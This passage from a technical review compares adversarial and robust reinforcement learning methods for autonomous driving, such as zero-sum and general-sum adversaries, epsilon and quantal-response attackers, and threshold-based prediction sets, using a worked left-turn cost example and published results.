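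That reply is weaker when the ego vehicle needs someone else to make room. A zero-sum adversary has no reason to give way, so a policy trained against it gets little practice in asking for a gap and receiving one. Schwarting and colleagues describe a car turning left that, without a model of other drivers' generosity, waits until every oncoming car has cleared the junction. The penalty for easing off is only 1 in the running example, but in a dense merge, a car that assumes nobody will yield may not get in at all.

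Early work used the adversary to represent errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction or a delayed steering response, rather than another driver. These errors have no interests, so the argument about payoffs does not apply to them. Researchers have still found reasons to drop the zero-sum reward in that setting.

### Paying the adversary for restraint

Ma and colleagues were in exactly that position, since their adversary disturbed the ego vehicle's own steering and acceleration on an empty road. Because strict competition trained poorly there, they changed the adversary's reward to

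$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\,r_{\text{ego}} + r_c$$

where the cooperative term r<sub>c</sub> adds 3 at each time step if the steering disturbance stays below its maximum, and another 3 if the acceleration disturbance does.

The bonus for holding back is intended to match the adversary to the learner. Early in training, a weak policy fails under almost any disturbance, so the adversary loses little by holding back and collects the bonus. As the policy improves, gentle disturbances no longer make it fail, and a strong push becomes worth the lost bonus.

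The rewards suggest that the adversary was milder than this description. The ego vehicle can earn at most 3.5 per step, and an adversary that holds back collects 6, so it comes out ahead by at least 2.5 on every step that the car stays on the road. Pushing the car off the road earns a one-off 5 and ends the drive. Unless the drive is nearly over, the adversary earns more by letting it continue.

Ma and colleagues also tried neural fictitious self-play, in which each network trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In the procedure of Pinto and colleagues, each network trains against only the latest version of its opponent. Ma and colleagues compared an ordinary policy, trained without disturbances, with four adversarially trained policies, which used each of the two procedures with and without the cooperative term. They ran each policy for 500 drives per test and counted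 leaving the road as a failure.

One test trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The ordinary policy had no failures at first but got rapidly worse as the adversary learned, while the policy trained with both changes never failed. Another test applied random disturbances from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. The policy with both changes never failed there either, and the ordinary policy was nearly as safe. Two further tests changed the car, one by limiting how fast the steering could move, to imitate a real test vehicle, and the other by varying the distance between the axles. In these tests, most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinary one on both safety and efficiency. Only the policy with both changes was safer, and it was slightly less efficient.

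Therefore, neither the cooperative term nor the averaging was enough on its own. This is evidence that training against a full-strength opponent can work poorly, even when the opponent represents only errors in the model of the car. The experiment had only one driver, so it is not evidence about how drivers treat one another.

### Paying the adversary only for collisions

Fan and colleagues change the reward in the opposite direction. Their adversary earns 1 for a collision and nothing for any other outcome, so it has no incentive to cause delay. The game is general-sum because the two rewards don't add up to zero, but this adversary is at least as hostile as a zero-sum one. A game can therefore be general-sum even if the other side doesn't want to avoid a crash.

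The adversary in their method, IGCARL, alters what the ego vehicle observes instead of driving another car. These observations are the ego vehicle's own speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of up to six neighbouring vehicles. At each step the adversary chooses a target acceleration for the ego vehicle, then searches for a small change to the observations, of size at most ε, that pushes the policy towards that acceleration. Small errors at successive steps can add up to a crash.

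The ego policy also trains under two constraints. Its actions on accurate observations must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's network, and its actions on altered observations must stay close to its actions on accurate ones.

Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL in SUMO on an unprotected left turn made by the ego vehicle, with 200 drives per condition. The table shows how often the vehicle completed the turn without a collision when trained with IGCARL, with SAC (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and with DARRL (the strongest earlier robust method in the comparison).

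| Limit on altered observations (ε) | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The improvement of at least 27.9 per cent reported in the abstract is relative to DARRL's success rate; the gain at the largest perturbation is 19 percentage points. At the smallest perturbation, IGCARL did slightly worse than both other methods. Both robust methods did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, although the stronger attack should be harder to resist, so the exact margins deserve some caution. The attacks came from the kind of adversary that IGCARL had trained against, which probably favoured it.

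These results do not show that the general-sum reward caused the improvement. DARRL's adversary already searched for perturbations that cause collisions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting collisions rather than any kind of loss. The methods also differ in whether the adversary plans several steps ahead and in how they constrain the ego policy. Fan and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train the same system once with a general-sum reward and once with a zero-sum reward.

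The results are also not evidence about the motives of other drivers, because the surrounding cars followed SUMO's ordinary traffic model throughout. An attacker who tampers with a car's sensors may want a crash, so a hostile reward is a fair model of that person.

### Misleading other drivers about the ego vehicle

Zhang, Xue and colleagues come closest to modeling traffic on the critics' premises. They object that a zero-sum attacker may rush into the opposite lane and hit the ego vehicle, the case shown in the head-on column of the left-turn table. Adding more such attackers also keeps them from reaching their own destinations, so dense traffic no longer behaves like real traffic.

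In the first stage, every car in a simulated junction, bottleneck, merge or roundabout learns to drive with an assigned social value orientation between 0° and 90°. Each car earns reward for speed and loses reward for crashing, leaving the road or entering the wrong lane. Its orientation determines how much weight it gives to the average reward of the other cars. Each car also receives its neighbours' orientations, so it can anticipate who is likely to yield.

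The second stage freezes this driving behaviour and trains the ego policy against an adversary. The adversary can only give the surrounding cars a false orientation for the ego vehicle. They then respond as they normally would to a driver more selfish or more generous than the ego vehicle is. At the bottleneck, for example, one car slowed down and occupied the lane that the ego vehicle was about to enter. The adversary's reward is the negative of the ego vehicle's, so this part of the game remains zero-sum.

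The attack is mild. Policies trained in ordinary simulated traffic completed their manoeuvre 1 to 6 percentage points less often when the adversary misreported the ego vehicle's orientation. Under FailMaker, an earlier method whose cars attack directly, the drop was 21 to 89 points. FailMaker originally used one or two attackers, but Zhang, Xue and colleagues extended it to all the surrounding cars to make the comparison fair. Some of its severity must come from the larger number of attackers.

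They then tested six policies, each from a different kind of training traffic, in four kinds of traffic without an adversary, using 192,000 drives in total. The policy trained against misreported orientations had the highest success rate in all four road layouts, and the policy trained against FailMaker had the lowest. One of the four test settings used the same frozen drivers as the most successful policy's training traffic, except that they received the ego vehicle's true orientation, so this traffic was less new to that policy than the comparison implies. All the drivers were simulated, and the designers had given them the motives that critics attribute to real drivers.

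The rewards in this comparison are evidence against the simple version of the critics' case. FailMaker's game was general-sum, because its attackers put some weight on their own progress, with orientations drawn at random between −90° and 90°. The adversary that produced the better policy had a strictly zero-sum reward. It trained the ego vehicle well because it could act only through drivers who were still trying to reach their own destinations without crashing.

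## Adversaries that act rarely or make mistakes

A designer can also weaken an adversary without changing what it controls. Pinto and colleagues did this by capping its force, but a cap is of little use at the junction, where the other car either comes head-on or doesn't. The designer can instead let the adversary act only some of the time, or make it choose badly. Either change should produce a policy that is more cautious than one trained on average cost and less timid than one trained with minimax, so at the left turn it would slow down.

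### An adversary that takes over with probability ε

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the policy choose an action at every time step. With probability ε (they write α), an adversary then replaces it with the action that does most harm to the total return. If π is the policy and ν the adversary, the machine behaves as if it followed the mixture

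$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi + \varepsilon\,\nu$$

At ε = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversary sometimes overrides the learner's own action instead of acting as another driver. Tessler and colleagues compare these overrides to a sudden push. They also study a version in which the adversary mixes a little of its own action into the learner's at every step, which they compare to a robot being heavier than expected.

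The sudden-push version has the better theory. It always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, whereas the best policy in the blended version may have to. An exact training procedure that alternates between the two sides also converges to the value of the game. The sudden-push version is a special case of training against an uncertainty set, one that contains every mixture of the nominal model with a share ε of adversarial behaviour. The designer only has to choose ε to define the set. Tessler and colleagues consider this a major advantage, though they concede that such a set cannot represent every kind of disturbance. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm for this problem that needs close to the minimum amount of data possible for any method.

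Tessler and colleagues tuned ε on a simulated hopping robot, trying five values from 0.01 to 0.2 and testing the resulting policies with no adversary on robots whose mass differed from that in training. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. They then used 0.1 on the other simulated tasks without retuning, and in most of them the policies outperformed ordinarily trained ones even when nothing interfered. The policies did worse than ordinarily trained ones on a pole-balancing task, possibly because an adversary of that strength makes the pole impossible to balance. Giving the adversary more training steps than the policy also made the results worse, although in the exact theory the order of optimisation makes no difference.

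### The left turn with an occasional adversary

Suppose the same rule governs the other car, so that an adversary picks its behaviour in a share ε of encounters and it follows the original probabilities in the rest. The cost of each ego action is then (1 − ε) times its average cost plus ε times its highest cost.

| Adversary may choose | ε | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
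| Any behaviour | 0.01 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 14.3 | Keep speed |
| Any behaviour | 0.02 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 18.2 | Stop |
| Waiting or turning late | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 10.4 | Keep speed |
| Waiting or turning late | 0.02 | 2.47 | 2.01 | 10.4 | Ease off |

If the head-on car is allowed, the best choice switches from keeping speed to stopping when ε passes about 0.015. Easing off is never the best choice, because the adversary can impose a cost of 1000 on either moving action and easing off has the higher average cost. If the adversary may only turn late, easing off becomes the best choice once ε exceeds about 0.0105. As under full minimax, the careful driver's choice is best only if the permitted set excludes the head-on car.

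Training against an ε adversary is therefore closer to average-cost training than the word "adversary" suggests. At ε = 0.02 the head-on car appears in about 2.1 per cent of encounters instead of 0.1 per cent, and the policy minimises its average cost in that traffic. The adversary's only role is to choose which behaviour gets the extra weight.

### A fixed number of attacks per drive

Tessler's adversary acts at random moments. At ε = 0.1 it would take over about three times in a drive of 30 steps, often when there is no danger. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* argues that real danger is concentrated in a few moments, and its method, CARRL, lets the adversary choose when to attack, in at most 5 of the 30 steps. The adversary observes how many attacks it has left and what the policy is about to do, then decides whether to attack and which acceleration to push the policy towards. Like the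 adversary of Fan and colleagues, it alters observations and earns reward only for crashes and similar failures.

Attacked steps are scarce under this limit, so the ego policy would hardly learn from them if it sampled its experience evenly. CARRL stores them separately and draws half of every training batch from that store. Like Fan and colleagues, it also limits how much an altered observation may change the policy's action.

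The table gives the share of drives in SUMO that completed the left turn without a collision.

| Limit on altered observations | SAC | SAC with a safety constraint | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.2% | 96.3% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.03 | 43.0% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.05 | 12.8% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 95.6% |
| 0.07 | 9.2% | 38.7% | 34.8% | 61.3% |

CARRL's lead is large, but it was tested against the same kind of adversary it had trained against. The baselines also look weak here, since Fan and colleagues measured DARRL at 98.5 per cent and SAC at 100 per cent without attacks, on what appears to be much the same task. CARRL also drove more slowly. Without attacks it averaged about 11 metres per second, while the other methods averaged between 12.6 and 13, so some of its safety may come from caution.

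A more useful comparison is with the same system trained without the five-attack limit, against an adversary that attacks at every step. The resulting policy did clearly worse than CARRL both when there were no attacks and when attacks were sparse, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* attributes this to too little undisturbed driving in training. Under continuous attack, CARRL had about 27 per cent fewer collisions than this policy, but its success rate was also about 6.5 per cent lower, so more of its drives must have ended with the car neither colliding nor getting through the junction.

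Limiting attacks within a drive does not make hostile drives rare. CARRL's adversary can attack in every drive. The left-turn table treats an encounter as a single choice, so one permitted attack per drive would let the other car come head-on every time, and the ego vehicle would stop.

### Quantal response

The second way to weaken an adversary is to let it make mistakes. Quantal response, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. If C(b) is the ego vehicle's expected cost when the other car takes behaviour b, an attacker of this kind chooses b with probability

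$$\nu(b) = \frac{\exp\!\left(C(b)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\!\left(C(b')/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature τ sets how error-prone the attacker is. As τ goes to zero, the attacker always picks the most damaging behaviour, which recovers the minimax adversary, and as τ goes to infinity, every behaviour becomes equally likely. When both sides respond to each other this way, the outcome is a quantal response equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium at zero temperature. Some randomness in the choice of attack helped ADV-0 train better driving policies.

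### Sharpening the adversary during training

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) uses the temperature to make adversarial training more stable. Its method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts almost at random, so the controller can first learn its task. QARL then lowers the temperature as the controller improves.

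QARL sets the temperature schedule automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over temperatures, and in each round it draws several and trains first the adversary and then the controller at each one. It then shifts the distribution as far towards zero as it can while keeping the controller's expected return above a fixed floor and limiting how much the distribution changes in one round. In a hopping task, the temperature fell while the controller's return was above the floor and stayed level or rose when the return dropped below it.

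Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated control tasks, none of them driving. After training each controller, they trained a new adversary against it. In separate tests without an adversary, they varied properties such as mass and friction. The figures are changes relative to SAC, which was trained without an adversary.

| Training method | Performance under attack | Robustness to changed conditions |
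|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' procedure | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised as the controller improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The third row is the closest comparison, because it applies the same kind of automatic schedule to the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. QARL did much better, so on these tasks an adversary that makes mistakes seems to be a better early opponent than one limited to weak forces. In the other rows, three kinds of adversarial training left controllers more vulnerable to attack than no adversarial training did. Reddi and colleagues deliberately used strong disturbing forces, which hindered learning in the other methods.

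QARL's target temperature is practically zero. The adversary's mistakes help the controller early in training, but by the end the controller faces the same fully rational opponent that Pinto and colleagues wanted. If training succeeded, a policy trained with QARL would still learn to stop in the left-turn example.

### An attacker who errs and a driver who errs

Keeping the temperature high doesn't help at the junction either. An attacker choosing entirely at random among the three behaviours comes head-on a third of the time, far above the 1.6 per cent at which stopping becomes the better choice, so the ego vehicle stops at every temperature. Randomness makes an attacker mild when it applies forces to a simulated robot, because the forces mostly cancel out, but not when it picks from a short list that includes a head-on crash.

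Researchers also use quantal response for something quite different. *EvoQRE* (2026) models ordinary drivers in traffic simulation, who pursue their own interests but choose imperfectly because of noisy perception, limited attention and differing attitudes to risk. (It uses a rationality parameter λ that works in reverse, so that a larger λ means fewer mistakes.) Papers describe both the imperfect attacker and the imperfect driver as having "bounded rationality", but the formulas differ in whose cost they contain. The driver's probabilities depend on the driver's own cost c<sub>other</sub>, with a minus sign:

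$$P(b) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-c_{\text{other}}(b)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\!\left(-c_{\text{other}}(b')/\tau\right)}$$

If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the attacker uses the ego vehicle's costs (0, 50 and 1000) and the driver uses the driver's own costs (1, 50 and 1000).

| Temperature τ | Attacker turns late | Attacker comes head-on | Driver turns late | Driver comes head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
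| 10 | almost never | almost always | 0.74% | about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> |
| 100 | 0.007% | 99.99% | 38% | 0.003% |
| 1000 | 22% | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Raising the temperature makes simulated cars err more often. This makes training traffic milder if the cars are attackers, but more dangerous if they are self-interested drivers.

The noisy driver leads the ego vehicle to ease off over a wide range of temperatures. If the other driver can see what the ego vehicle is doing, keeping speed is best below a temperature of about 14, easing off is best from there to about 600, and stopping is best above that. At a temperature of 14, the other driver turns late in about 3 per cent of encounters. But at the low temperatures that resemble competent driving, head-on cars are practically impossible under the model, so the policy would get no practice with them.

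### Weighting mistakes by what usually happens

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of the random attacker by giving the attacker a prior, a probability distribution over what normally occurs. The attacker multiplies each option's prior probability by the exponential term, which is equivalent to penalising its KL divergence from the prior. A high temperature then returns it to normal behaviour, and it never chooses an option with zero prior probability. With the original traffic probabilities as the prior, an attacker at τ = 1000 comes head-on in 0.27 per cent of encounters in which the ego vehicle keeps its speed, compared with 57 per cent without the prior.

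Nakanishi and colleagues also show that using a different measure of divergence in the same problem produces an attacker that usually acts at random and sometimes takes the worst option. In both cases the attacker perturbs observations, so applying the idea to another car extends their work.

Computing the weighted distribution exactly is infeasible, so the attacker draws N samples from the prior and chooses among them, favouring the ones that hurt the policy. At a very low temperature it takes the worst of the N. At the junction, an attacker that draws ten behaviours at the original rates and takes the worst comes head-on in about 1 per cent of encounters and turns late in about 9.5 per cent. The costs are then 14.7 for keeping speed, 11.0 for easing off and 13.9 for stopping, so the ego vehicle eases off, even though the head-on car is still in the permitted set. It makes the same choice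 for any N from 3 to 14.

This works where the ε adversary failed because the sampled attacker raises the rates of both dangerous behaviours. The ε adversary puts all its extra probability on the worst one, a car coming head-on, and slowing down doesn't help against that.

### Drivers who misjudge one another

A driver can also cause a crash by acting sensibly on a wrong belief about what other drivers will do. Level-k reasoning models this by assigning each driver a level. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule, and each higher-level driver does what is best if everyone else is one level lower. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), a level-0 driver facing an obstacle in the road brakes hard without thinking about the car behind. A level-1 driver expects the car behind to brake too late and changes lanes instead.

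Suppose that level-0 ego vehicles at the junction slow down for any oncoming car. A level-1 driver would then turn across the ego vehicle's path and hit it if it kept its speed. No driver in this account wants a crash or chooses at random. A head-on car can appear only if the designer includes it in the level-0 behaviour, because its driver incurs a cost of at least 400 whatever the ego vehicle does.

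*CHARMS* (2025) assumes that drivers think others reason one level below them, and cites evidence of human overconfidence in support. This assumption also simplifies training, because each level is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem against traffic whose policy is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) trains merging policies one level at a time and stops at level 4, arguing that level 2 or 3 describes people better than a Nash equilibrium does. That finding comes from behavioural game theory in general, and *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cautions that the depth people reach may depend on the game.

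Evidence from real traffic gives less support to the higher levels of reasoning. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) tested its models on two large sets of recorded driving and found that a sufficiently rich level-0 model captured most of what drivers did. For planning, it recommends choosing a response that works against several types of reasoner at once.

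### Training against a group of adversaries

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) train a group of adversaries together and score the policy by its average return against the worst k of them. Their example is a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physically impossible conditions. A policy that prepares for these will fly worse in conditions that do occur, and averaging over several adversaries is meant to reduce the effect of one implausible worst case.

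As written, the objective softens the worst case less than it seems to, because each adversary in the group can learn the same worst attack. If they all do, the average over the worst k equals the worst case. Any softening has to come from adversaries that still differ because training is incomplete. Even adversaries that stayed different wouldn't help at the junction, because the average counts them equally however unlikely their behaviour is. With one adversary for each behaviour and k = 2, the costs are 525 for keeping speed, 501 for easing off and 205 for stopping, so stopping still has the lowest cost.

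In a later paper by largely the same team, *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) observe that two errors in adversarial training do not cancel out. An incomplete search for the worst adversary makes training too optimistic, and permitting implausible adversaries makes it too pessimistic. Their method therefore searches for the worst distribution of adversaries, and counters the optimism by having the policy maximise a low quantile of its return instead of the average. They report more robust policies than earlier methods produced, and a version that needs less computation and performs almost as well.

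An unrestricted distribution over adversaries would put all its weight on the single worst one, so the benefit depends on the restriction that keeps the distribution spread out. If that restriction ignores how often each behaviour occurs, the objection to the worst-k average applies here too.

### Setting ε and τ from data

Researchers have mostly chosen these numbers by trial. Tessler and colleagues chose ε from results on the hopping robot. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), a follow-up to Nakanishi and colleagues' work, varies how often the adversary acts from task to task, and on one simulated robot it also tries lowering the temperature from 1000 to 4 during training. Values chosen for their scores in simulation don't estimate any quantity in real driving.

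The designer can at least estimate ε by treating it as the share of encounters in which the other car does the most harmful thing. At the junction, about 200 encounters without a head-on car would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, the value of 0.015 at which stopping becomes the best choice. The estimate has to match the time scale on which the adversary acts. With a value of 0.1 per time step, as on the hopping robot, the adversary would take over at least once in 96 per cent of 30-step drives. Once data fix the rate of each behaviour separately, the adversary has no choices left, and the method becomes average-cost training with better estimates.

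The driver's temperature can be fitted to logged choices, as economists do with such models, by finding the value that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The fitted value depends on the assumed costs, because doubling both the temperature and every cost leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature fitted under one cost function therefore can't be used with another.

No single temperature fits the running example either. A temperature τ of about 10.7 gives late turns their assumed rate of 1 per cent, but it gives a head-on car a probability of about 10<sup>−41</sup>. Raising that probability to the assumed one in a thousand takes a temperature of about 157, at which drivers turn late in 42 per cent of encounters. If drivers who fall asleep account for the head-on cars, they are not weighing costs badly, so a separate rate for such events would describe them better than a higher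 temperature.

An attacker's temperature is even harder to estimate, since ordinary driving logs contain almost nobody who is trying to cause a crash. The prior that Nakanishi and colleagues use is easier to estimate from data, because engineers can measure sensor noise and traffic logs give a rough prior for other cars. The designer must still choose the temperature and the number of samples. At the junction, drawing 14 samples instead of 15 determines whether the ego vehicle eases off or stops.

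## Planning against every behaviour a human model finds plausible

An adversary that samples from a prior rarely comes head-on, because head-on cars are rare. A planner can use the same information more bluntly. It takes a model of human driving, discards every behaviour less probable than some threshold δ, and plans for the worst of the rest. In symbols, the remaining behaviours form the uncertainty set

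$$\mathcal{U}_\delta = \{\, b : P_0(b) \ge \delta \,\}$$

and the ego vehicle picks the action whose highest cost over 𝒰<sub>δ</sub> is lowest.

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, developed such a predictor for a robot moving near a walking person. At each moment, the predictor excludes actions whose probability under the human model is too low and treats the rest as equally likely. It is meant to fall between two older kinds of prediction. One computes everywhere the person could physically get to, which leaves the robot little room to move. The other forecasts a full probability distribution, which can give high probability to the wrong motion. In the paper's example, the robot predicts that the person will walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them.

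At the left turn, a threshold of 0.005 keeps the late turn (probability 0.01) and drops the head-on car (0.001), so the ego vehicle eases off. A threshold of 0.0005 keeps both, so the vehicle stops. Any threshold above 0.01 leaves only the waiting car, so the vehicle maintains its speed.

The probabilities of behaviours inside the set do not affect the plan, which makes it less sensitive to errors in them. At a threshold of 0.005, the estimated rate of late turns could halve and the estimated rate of head-on cars could rise almost fivefold without changing the chosen plan. This tolerance is useful because models of human driving are often poorly calibrated for rare behaviour.

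The result depends on how the designer divides behaviour into types. If the model split the late turn into a sharp, a medium and a wide version, each with a probability of about 0.0033, all three would fall below 0.005 and the ego vehicle would keep its speed. A designer can reduce this problem by keeping the smallest set of behaviours whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 99 per cent.

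### How long another driver can stay ambiguous

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) uses a threshold set to work out how long the ego vehicle should hedge. In its example, the ego vehicle is turning left at a junction without signals, and a car in the opposing lane will either go straight on or turn. Avoiding both paths for the whole manoeuvre is safe but slow. A contingency plan avoids both for a short time, then branches into a separate plan for each path. It is safe only if the ego vehicle can tell by the branching time which way the other car is going.

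The ego vehicle starts with a probability for each goal and updates it about every 0.09 seconds from the other car's steering. Bajcsy and colleagues calculate the longest time it could take to become 90 per cent sure of the true goal if the driver tries to hide it. They allow only steering actions with a probability of at least 0.27 given the true goal, because a driver who could steer in any way might never complete the manoeuvre. The ego vehicle then branches at the longer of the times calculated for the two goals.

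In simulation, they compared this with avoiding both paths throughout and with branching after a fixed 0.33 seconds. They varied the cars' starting speeds, the other driver's goal and the ego vehicle's starting belief about that goal. The table gives averages. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the ego vehicle's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
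|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids both paths throughout | not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches at the calculated time | correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the calculated time | wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
| Branches at the calculated time | even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

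With the calculated time, the planner kept nearly the same average gap as full caution and got the ego vehicle closer to its goal, though a wrong starting belief removed most of this gain. Some runs may still have ended in contact, because the gap's standard deviation was 0.77 to 0.88 metres, larger than its average.

The threshold of 0.27 applies to each step of 0.09 seconds. If every action over the 20 steps of the calculation had exactly that probability, the whole path would have a probability of about four in a trillion. The set would include that path but exclude a single steering action with a probability of 0.2, so a threshold on single steps is a poor guide to how rare the excluded manoeuvres are. Bajcsy and colleagues explain why they need a threshold but not why it should be 0.27, and they use 0.15 in an example with a walking person.

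### Widening predictions when the model fails

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot check its human model against what the person does. The model is quantal response, written with β, the inverse of the temperature. Researchers usually interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far to trust the model. For example, a person who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see seems irrational under the robot's model, although the detour is sensible.

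The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every observed movement. When the person does something the model considered unlikely, low values of β become more probable and the forecast of where the person will go spreads out. The planner rejects any point on its path where the forecast chance of a collision is above 1 per cent, so a wider forecast keeps the robot further from the person. Older observations gradually lose influence, so the robot's trust in the model can recover.

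The experiment used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, and a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) had to fly past them. It compared the adaptive method with a robot that always relied on its model (β = 10) and one that hardly relied on it (β = 0.05).

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people walked around the spill, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and the other two came closer. It also reached its goal sooner.
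- When people walked to a goal the robot did not know about, all three kept similar distances, and the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and a person on foot differs greatly from a car at a junction. The 1 per cent limit also allows paths with a higher total risk because, to save computing time, the planner treats the highest chance of a collision at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with a 1 per cent risk at each of ten moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

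*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to driving with Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the motion of road users. When another driver departs from the forecast, the method enlarges the forecast's spread, keeps the range of steering and acceleration that holds a chosen share of the probability, and computes everywhere the other car could go within that range. A second network learns these regions in advance for many levels of trust in the forecast, because computing them on the road would be too slow. In one simulated example, another driver makes an unexpected U-turn, and the method detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would with the unadjusted forecast, in time for the ego vehicle to stop before the line. The designer still has to choose how far the spread can grow.

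The left-turn example shows what this adds to a fixed threshold. Suppose δ is 0.005 and the oncoming driver is the noisy driver of the quantal response model, who can see what the ego vehicle is doing. The ego vehicle keeps its speed if it estimates a temperature below about 9, slows down if the estimate is between about 9 and 217, and stops if it is higher. An oncoming driver who behaves as expected would not delay the ego vehicle, while one who began to act strangely would make it slow down and eventually stop. This is closer to careful human driving than a single rule for every oncoming car would be.

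It works only if the strange behaviour starts early enough. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which such a predictor could assign a 90 per cent probability to its model being wrong. For a simulated pedestrian in a bookshop, observed about twice a second, it was between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. Detection took longest in cramped parts of the shop, where almost any movement could fit the expected route. It also took longer when the robot's initial confidence in the model was higher. A car's sensors update much faster, but lanes confine cars in a similar way, and a driver who has fallen asleep may look normal until the car begins to drift.

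### Sets built from recorded driving

A designer can also skip the human model and build the set from recorded trajectories. In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) recorded 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a driving simulator. An optimiser then found the narrowest band of positions that contained a chosen share of the trajectories and discarded the rest as outliers. They did this separately for lane keeping and lane changing.

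They then checked how many validation trajectories stayed inside the band. The table also shows how much smaller the band was than a generic prediction based on the car's speed.

| Share of trajectories kept | Lane keeping: new trajectories inside | Lane keeping: reduction in area | Lane changing: new trajectories inside | Lane changing: reduction in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
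| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

A band that contained 90 per cent of the original trajectories contained only about 70 per cent of the new ones. Even a band that contained all the original trajectories missed 16 per cent of the new lane changes. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser tends to remove trajectories with extreme steering first, because they widen the band most. These are likely to be among the most important trajectories for safety.

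### Uncertainty about the type of driver

The sets so far contain actions or paths, but *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that is unsure what kind of situation it is in. Its motivating example is an autonomous car that treats every human driver as aggressive, whatever the driver has just done, and blocks traffic while it waits for the road to clear.

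The method sorts situations into groups. During each run, the policy keeps a belief, which gives a probability for each group, and updates it from what it observes. Because this belief may be wrong, training uses the worst belief in which no group's probability differs from the policy's estimate by more than ξ. The uncertainty set contains beliefs about groups, and the mixture of situations within each group stays fixed.

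Suppose that 95 per cent of drivers at the junction are attentive and always wait. The other 5 per cent are inattentive, and they wait with probability 0.78, turn late with probability 0.2 and come head-on with probability 0.02. Together the two groups reproduce the original traffic exactly. The next table gives each action's average cost for each group, and its highest average cost when ξ is 0.1, which lets the share of inattentive drivers rise to 15 per cent.

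| Traffic | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Inattentive drivers | 30 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| Worst belief about the groups, ξ = 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Worst belief about single behaviours, ξ = 0.1 | 101.5 | 101.9 | 49.4 |

Under the group method, the ego vehicle eases off, even though the model includes the head-on car. In the last row, the same allowance of 0.1 applies to the three behaviours directly. The worst belief then puts the whole allowance on the head-on car, so that car appears in about 10 per cent of encounters, and the ego vehicle stops. Grouping helps because an inattentive driver is much more likely to turn late than to come head-on, and the worst belief must keep that ratio. Xu, Huang and colleagues prove in general that, for the same ξ, the worst case over groups is never worse than the worst case over their members.

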